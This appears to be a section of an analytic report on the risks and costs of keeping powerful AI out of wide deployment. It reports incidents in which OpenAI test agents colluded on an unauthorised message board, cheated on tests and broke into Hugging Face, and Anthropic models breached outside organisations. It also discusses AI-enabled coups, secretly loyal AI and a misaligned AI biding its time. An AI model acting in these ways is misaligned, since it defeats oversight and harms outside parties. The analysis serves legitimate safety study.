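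Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 1,200 agents used the board to try to cheat on their test, and about 700 took part in the attack (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). Some agents objected to certain tasks on ethical grounds, but others carried on in their place. A 95% refusal rate is therefore not very reassuring with 1,200 copies, since about 60 would be expected to go ahead.

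OpenAI limited the investigation. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the investigators had only a few days in OpenAI's offices and could examine only the week of the attack, although the agents' activity went back about two months. We therefore know a good deal about the attack but much less about how it developed. The investigators also used AI to analyse the agents' records, and METR's chief scientist said that it often accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily. Other inspectors who rely on AI to check AI may have the same problem.

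The Indian Express mentions similar but smaller incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models, including an internal one, had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. There may be other incidents, because reporting is voluntary for American companies, which Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained about after the Hugging Face attack.

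Engadget interprets the attack as a failure of safeguards in a research test, not a sign that AI agents are about to take over. That seems right about the scale of the danger, since the agents stole data but nobody has reported that they hurt anyone. One advantage of limited deployment is that OpenAI could stop the tests without cutting off hospitals or banks.

But the research setting also made the attack possible. OpenAI had removed protections that customers would have had, because it thought a system under test couldn't affect anyone else. The unreleased model had no users outside the company, so by this report's definitions it was developed but not widely deployed, yet it broke into another company. Limited deployment restricts who may use a system, but not which computers the system can reach.

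### How a small group could seize power

Limited deployment leaves powerful AI with a few people, who might use it against everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a company executive, head of state or military officer could take over a country with AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

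Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. A coup may need very few people if the rest of the army stands aside. According to 80,000 Hours, 60 troops removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Governing afterwards takes far more people, so that is where AI could make the biggest difference.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove the need for human support. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person, so nobody would be left to refuse an order or go on strike. Someone could train AI to appear to serve the law while being secretly loyal to them, and to pass that loyalty on to every later system it helped build. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into military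 equipment.

Limited deployment makes some of these routes harder and others easier. An army that doesn't use powerful AI has no secretly loyal AI soldiers to turn against the government. But internal deployment gives one organisation the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues worry about. That organisation could try to take control of military robots that run on weaker AI, or design better ones. A coup would be much harder if courts, journalists, opposition parties and rival companies had equally capable AI to help them detect and resist it.

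Davidson and colleagues want independent audits for secret loyalties, monitoring of AI systems' activity, openness about their capabilities, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. They also propose technical limits on how people can use the AI that a leader couldn't remove alone. They admit that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards. But they think people are less likely to attempt a coup if they never see a clear opportunity. They also think that even powerful leaders have reason to support the safeguards now, before anyone knows who would benefit from a coup.

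80,000 Hours also suggests training AI to follow the law and sharing its capabilities more widely. A developer could share capabilities and still limit deployment by giving a few independent institutions access without selling the system to the public. Project Glasswing partly did this, but Anthropic alone decided which organisations were important and trustworthy enough to have the model. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* points this out. It describes Anthropic's behaviour as responsible, but warns that plotters or governments could pressure whichever company controls access.

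### What critics say about the coup argument

One critic, in a discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong, argued that a human takeover could be less bad than a takeover by misaligned AI. Suppose that rule by a small group would destroy 10% of the future's value, while an AI takeover would destroy all of it. Suppose too that a coup would end the race between developers and, with it, the danger of an AI takeover. Without a coup, the expected share of value lost would equal the chance of an AI takeover, so a coup would be better whenever that chance was above 10%.

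A reply in the same discussion was that successful coups wouldn't be spread randomly across possible futures. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because most humans would oppose the plan and couldn't be used to keep the AI in check. A misaligned AI would probably take power for itself. If the AI handed power to the human instead, that would suggest it was fairly obedient and that an AI takeover had been unlikely anyway. If the chance of an AI takeover in those futures was only 2%, the coup would replace a future worth 98% with one worth 90%.

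This reply weakens the critic's argument but doesn't refute it, because a coup leader might mistakenly believe they were in charge while the AI waited for a better moment. The reply also depends heavily on the 10% figure. A dictator whose AI soldiers never disobeyed could stay in power for a very long time, and the post introducing the report suggests that one person's rule over the world might be even worse than an AI takeover.

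Efforts to prevent a coup could also encourage one. 80,000 Hours warns that if powerful people think their rivals are preparing to seize control, they might try to do it first. Government supervision could stop a company's executives from taking over but make it easier for officials to do so. Power may stay distributed even without special measures. AI's advantage in persuasion or research could turn out to be small, and voters, legislators and the media would resist losing their influence if they could see what was happening. Secrecy would weaken that resistance, so these groups would need to know what the system can do even if they couldn't use it.

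### What people would lose

Keeping powerful AI out of wide use would also lead to preventable deaths and lower incomes. Researchers with private access could still develop new drugs for everyone, but a villager with no doctor nearby couldn't ask the AI about a child's fever.

80,000 Hours estimates that about half of the world's output, or $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI could do a large part of this work more cheaply, the gains could be enormous. As a modest example, suppose that wide use raised annual economic growth from 3% to 4%. After 20 years, the world economy would be 21% larger than at 3% growth. A family whose income started at $3,000 a year and grew with the economy would have about $6,600 a year instead of $5,400. The family might gain less, or even lose, if AI took its jobs and the profits went to the AI's owners.

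Suppose that wide use of AI in medicine would prevent 5% of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. A ten-year delay would then result in 30 million more deaths. For a rough idea of whether the delay would be worth it, we can compare that number with the expected deaths from AI implied by the 2023 survey's medians. If the world's population is eight billion, and we count an outcome that cuts it by more than half as four billion deaths, the estimates for extinction and population collapse imply about 45 million expected deaths for the skeptics and about 1.4 billion for the concerned group.

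To prevent more deaths than it causes, the delay would have to remove about two-thirds of the risk by the skeptics' estimates, but only about 2% by the concerned group's. It would have to prevent the catastrophes, not just postpone them. If medical researchers could use the AI during the delay and this preserved 80% of the health benefits, the delay would cause six million deaths instead of 30 million. It would then need to remove only about 13% of the risk by the skeptics' estimates.

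These figures count only deaths among people alive at one time. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that if we value future people's lives as much as our own, reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. On that view, a decade without powerful AI hardly matters if it makes the future even slightly safer. Bostrom acknowledged that speed matters much more if we care only about people who already exist, because delay could deprive them of the chance to live far longer. The loss is therefore most serious for someone who prioritizes people alive today and thinks AI is already fairly safe. A patient with an incurable disease may also reasonably consider the loss that serious.

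### No use, internal use and restricted access

The scenario of powerful AI without wide deployment includes at least three different arrangements, and each leaves different risks.

| | No use at all | Internal use only | Restricted outside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the public | Only after theft or a leak | Only after theft or a leak | Also possible through a careless or dishonest approved user |
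| Loss of control | Very low once testing stops | High if the AI does AI research with little oversight | Much the same, but outsiders may notice faults sooner |
| Seizure of power | Low unless someone secretly starts using the AI | Highest, because one organisation has sole access | Lower if the users are independent of the owner |
| Dependence on faulty AI | None | Mostly inside the owner's organisation | Also in the approved organisations |
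| Benefits lost | Nearly all | Most services and some inventions | Many services, but fewer inventions |

Not using the system at all is the safest arrangement while it lasts, provided that testing also stops. OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a developer that keeps running experiments on an unused system still faces some of the same danger. If the weights are only stored, the main remaining risks are that someone steals them or that the owner starts using them. But the public loses nearly all the benefits, which makes this arrangement hard to justify for long.

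Internal use is the weakest option as a safety measure. It keeps the system away from criminals, but it allows everything that Stix and colleagues warn about, including AI research hidden from outsiders and a small group having capabilities that nobody else has. A company could reduce these risks by not using the AI for research on its successors and by letting independent inspectors examine how staff use it, though the inspectors would need more than a few days on site.

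Giving some outsiders access carries a somewhat higher risk of misuse than giving them none, but it can help people outside the company find faults and resist a takeover. How much it helps depends on how independent they are of the developer. If a developer shared its system with 200 organisations but could cut off any that criticised it, they would add hardly any independent oversight.
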